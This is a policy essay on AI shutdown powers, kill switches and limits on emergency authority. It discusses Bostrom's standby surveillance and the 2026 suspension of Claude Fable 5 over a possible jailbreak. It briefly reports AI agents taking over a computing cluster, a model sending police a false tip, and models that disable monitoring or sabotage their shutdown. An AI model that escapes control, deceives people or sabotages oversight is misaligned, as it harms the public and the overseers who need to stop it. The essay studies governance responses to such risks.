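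Bill Gates prefers mandatory monitoring to kill switches. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems are not yet at the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". OpenAI's agents did take over one of its computing clusters in July, though the company contained them. Gates is probably right that monitoring matters more at present, since OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents and a kill switch can't be used until someone notices the problem.

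The Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). President Trump had said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a vetoed bill with every Democrat's support could still need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin sees signs that kill switches and incident reporting might attract that many, but he is less sure about them than about tighter export controls.

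Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill before its term ended on 3 January 2027, after which he would have to reintroduce it. He will have more influence in the next Congress, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post. The FRONTIER Act may stop being bipartisan. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, was rewriting it to leave stricter state laws in force and that Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner on the bill, had not agreed to the changes.

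In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, acting without a statute, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put an official in charge of designing the process. Even a strict deadline helps only after a company has noticed the problem. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before any reporting deadline would have started running.

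### Why critics fear a power that is ready to use

A government with a shutdown power may use it when it should not. Winter and Bullock consider three versions of this objection and change their programme in response to the last.

The simplest objection is that regulators who are given a new power will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock admit that they cannot rule this out. They reply that deliberately weakening regulators is a short-sighted way to prevent overregulation, and that elected politicians should oversee the agencies instead. They add that most of what they propose, such as reporting, testing and hiring, gives officials little they could abuse. That is a fair defence of their own proposals, but it does not extend to a power to shut models down. Their safeguard for the United States is also incomplete, because it relies partly on the White House to supervise agencies,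 and the White House may itself abuse the power.

Another version of the objection is that flexible rules reduce democratic legitimacy too much, especially if agencies skip public consultation to act faster. Winter and Bullock accept that flexibility and legitimacy must be balanced, but argue that an unprepared government is more likely to do something extremely undemocratic, such as taking over AI development in a secret crash programme. This is plausible, provided that governments consult the public before a crisis, because emergency powers drafted in private and held in reserve would also lack legitimacy.

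The most serious objection is that leaders will use their control over AI to entrench themselves, remove democratic checks and punish their enemies. Winter and Bullock are largely persuaded by this, so they do not recommend expanding emergency authorities like the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. AI risk researchers long favoured such powers because an escaped AI system or an engineered pandemic would require quick action. Winter and Bullock prefer measures that help a government protect its citizens without equally helping it to threaten them. They also suggest barring officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.

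Their caution, however, means that a government following their programme would have people able to recognise a runaway model, but those people might still have to apply an old law beyond its intended purpose to stop it.

### Bostrom's standby surveillance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the argument for preparing much further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. A few people out of billions would have done it, and no city would have been safe.

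Nick Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, nothing can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

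Bostrom's two general remedies are extremely effective policing and effective global governance. He illustrates the first with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck. Software would analyse the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. Some black balls might leave no time to build such a system later, which is a reason to develop the capability in advance and leave it switched off, though Bostrom does not say that the world should build it now.

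He acknowledges that this creates a risk even if nobody intends to turn the system on. To reduce that risk, he suggests designing the system so that several independent parties must consent before it can operate, and so that each official sees only the information they need.

The obvious objection is that the standby system could itself cause an existential catastrophe. A permanent world dictatorship would destroy most of humanity's potential even if everyone survived. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that past totalitarian regimes were unstable partly because people could compare them with freer countries. Under a world government, there would be no other countries for comparison. He guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand.

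Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance over 50 years of a black ball that only standby surveillance could stop, and that somebody seizing the surveillance system for good would be equally bad. If the chance of seizure is 0.2 per cent each year, it is about 9.5 per cent over 50 years, and building the system would be a mistake even if it worked perfectly. If the yearly chance is 0.05 per cent, the total is about 2.5 per cent, and the system is worth having only if it would stop the black ball at least half the time. Nobody knows the real figures, but the risk of seizure exists in every year that the system stands ready, including years when there is no black ball to stop.

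Ordering a data centre to shut down is far less dangerous than watching everyone on Earth, although some of the verification tools proposed for AI could also be used for surveillance. Leicht raises a more relevant worry in *Locked Down*, which is that a government that controls the best AI could use it to monitor chips and watch rival developers, which would help it keep that control. He expects the American state to tighten its hold on AI whatever critics say, through improvised measures that officials often partly reverse but never fully abandon. He wants to divide this power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outsiders.

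### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government had no law for halting a dangerous AI model, but its actions still led to two being withdrawn. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a private letter that the company needed permission before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. According to RecentlyHeard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls On Claude Fable 5*, this included Anthropic's own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic responded by disabling both models.

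Officials worried that people could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the order was based on a misunderstanding about a possible jailbreak of Fable 5, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again from late June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

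The lack of a purpose-built power made this response worse. Export law distinguishes between foreigners and Americans, but an American criminal could exploit a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. A law that allowed graduated orders might have let officials disable the models' hacking abilities and leave the rest available. The department also acted by private letter, so the public could not judge its reasons. Ghaffary and Eastland report doubts about whether export controls can lawfully regulate access to a model (*US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*).

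In return for getting its models back, Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI, which had received no such order, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved. The government now had something like a licensing system without a vote by any legislature.

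The proposed laws may not have done better. The Kill Switch Act's sponsors cited the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 among their reasons for the bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. But the bill's triggers mainly concern models that act against their developers' intentions, so they might not cover a jailbreak, which is something people do to a model. Fable 5 was also only days old, so it would probably have failed the annual revenue test.

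Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk before ordering the suspension. That might have been difficult, given that the department withdrew its order within three weeks. A purpose-built law might therefore have prevented the suspension. This would have been an improvement only if the alarm was false, and the published evidence is not enough to tell whether it was.

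A new law would not have stopped the department from sending its letter either. Unless Congress made the new procedure the only lawful way to halt a model, officials could still use whichever power had the fewest conditions.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

The earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, involved no emergency. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. The company insisted on contract terms barring their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026, after the talks failed, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. News Anyway says this was reportedly the first time the government had publicly applied the label to an American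 company.

Anthropic sued in two courts. An appeals panel in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the designation, but a federal judge paused it with a preliminary injunction. The litigation was still going on in July.

Winter and Bullock think the government was abusing powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime to punish a company for taking a lawful position in a negotiation. They also find the case uncomfortable for anyone who wants emergency powers, because a government might need to take the same steps quickly in a real crisis, cutting an AI company out of defence supply chains or forcing it to change a model.

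Here the lack of a broad shutdown power probably made the outcome better. The designation threatened Anthropic's defence business, but a shutdown order could have threatened all of its sales, and the company might have given in before any court could hear the case. Because a law about foreign sabotage fits a dispute over contract terms poorly, Anthropic also had an argument to make in court. A narrow shutdown law, covering cases such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown, would have added much less to the department's leverage, because refusing a contract term is plainly not such a case.

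### Limits on triggers, scope and duration

The Cato Institute, which is generally hostile to AI regulation, accepts that an AI emergency could happen and wants legislatures to limit emergency powers before anyone is tempted to abuse them. Its proposals are mainly about state governors. Many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include almost any "man-made" threat to life or property, and then let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement or seize private property. Cato proposes these limits:

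- A governor could declare an AI emergency only on objective, verifiable findings, for instance from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a company's own warning would not be enough.
- The declaration would lapse within a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it.
- It would expire after a fixed time, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence.
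- The law would list the powers available in an AI emergency and exclude the most sweeping, such as seizing property.

Cato's evidence comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters changed their constitution in 2021 so that an emergency declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and Kentucky and Ohio passed limits of their own. Cato complains that these reforms came after governors had already used the powers, which made the reforms needlessly partisan.

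These examples show that open-ended powers provoke a backlash and that limits are easier to agree on beforehand. They do not show how much harm the powers did, or whether earlier limits would have cost lives. A government can also get round a limit, as happened in Michigan. Within days of the ruling, the state's health department reimposed many of the restrictions under a separate public health law, much as the Commerce Department later used export controls.

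Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* proposes that a federal law require the government to prove its case to a judge before shutting down a model, with a faster procedure for imminent dangers. The law would also name the agency responsible. Cato cites a draft bill from Anthropic as an example of a clear threshold. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

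Applying that threshold requires judgement, because officials can count 50 deaths after a disaster but can only estimate beforehand whether a model is likely to cause them. If they wait for the deaths, the trigger is useless against an existential catastrophe. The behaviours in the Kill Switch Act are a better compromise. Independent testers can establish from logs that a model has disabled its monitoring, and they may be able to do so before anyone is hurt. Both the company and the courts must trust these testers, so even the limits on emergency power depend on governance capacity.

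A 14-day limit on the 12 June order would have made little difference for Fable 5. The order would have ended on 26 June, four days before the department lifted it. A hearing within two or three days could have helped far more, because officials would have had to explain what was wrong with the model.

A judge's approval is a much weaker check on the government if only the government appears in court. For years a secret court approved the collection of Americans' phone records after hearing only from the government's lawyers. When an appeals court heard both sides in 2015, it ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorised the programme. An AI shutdown order could take effect at once but expire after 72 hours unless a judge confirmed it after hearing from both the government and the company. The government could then stop a runaway model without waiting for a hearing, and a mistaken order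 would last only three days.

The default when nobody acts also matters. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents routinely do. The emergency President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than forty years later. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did twice in 2019 to preserve his emergency over the Mexican border. Cato's rule is a stronger check because the power lapses unless the legislature votes to keep it.

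Limits of this kind address the fear of overeager regulators well. They partly address the worry about democratic legitimacy, since a legislature would set the terms and vote on each extension. They protect against concentrated power only while courts and legislatures can still make a government obey. That protection is probably enough to justify a shutdown law, because the most likely abuse is a bad order that a court can reverse, and the alternative is an export-control letter with no hearing. It is not enough to justify Bostrom's standby surveillance, because a government that seized such a system could use it against the people who were supposed to enforce the limits.
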